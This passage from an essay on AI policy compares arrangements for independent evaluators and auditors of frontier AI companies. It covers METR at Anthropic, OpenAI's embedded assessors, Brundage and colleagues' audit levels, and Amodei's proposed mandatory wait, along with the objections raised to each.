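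A fixed wait lengthens the development cycle proportionally more as development gets faster. If a company needs six months to produce each new model, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most half. If AI researchers cut those six months to one, the same wait could make the cycle four times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep doing research with older models. It might also build a series of slightly better models, none of which counted as significantly more capable.

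In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners report to regulators with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR has to rely on persuasion and publicity.

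OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. An agreed scope could repeat the weakness in the 737 MAX's certification, where Boeing influenced what the FAA examined. If the assessors may look only at certain systems, they could miss dangers in the others.

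*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal system. Auditors would check a company's safety claims with access to its models, training methods, records and staff, and would also cover models used only internally. Each audit would carry one of four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, because nobody can yet carry out the top two.

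They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. This would suit AI better than a certificate that stays valid after the company has modified the model. They worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and propose a body to audit the auditors. They call for standard terms and other ways of paying for audits, because companies that pay for their own may choose lenient auditors.

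| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | Evaluators inside companies, plus mandatory testing | Companies disclose serious incidents | Yes, for government or licensed testers |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic may require narrow redactions but has no veto | None reported |
| OpenAI's assessors | Within an agreed scope | Independent, but OpenAI may redact and ask for delays | None reported |
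| Brundage and colleagues | Deep access to models, records and staff | Summaries or redacted reports | None among their eight design principles |

Only Amodei's proposal would give testers stopping authority, and it has drawn the strongest opposition. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits. White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to their column as summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors.

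The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic knows better than any legislator which rules it could easily meet, but the details of the plan are evidence against it. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare most start-ups, and a leader that had to wait would give its rivals time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and says that complying with the law should not protect companies from lawsuits, whereas a company trying to shield itself would probably have asked for the opposite.

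In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks says of fears about AI that "this is becoming a panic", and he thinks developers should be responsible for the safety of their own technology. That would leave the people who have promised a release date in charge of evaluation and of deciding whether to stop. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate".

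Competition with China may be the most serious practical objection. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait could use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and every major model would require another wait. Amodei proposes tightening export controls on China while seeking an agreement with it on safety. If neither works, a US government might shorten the wait just when the models were becoming most dangerous.

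These arrangements would also be harder to use in a state-run project. The government would have to block its own model, and the outside evaluators would need clearances from the organisation they were evaluating. METR can publish its findings from Anthropic with narrow redactions, but officials in a classified project could withhold the whole report, and everyone with permission to read it might answer to the project's leaders.
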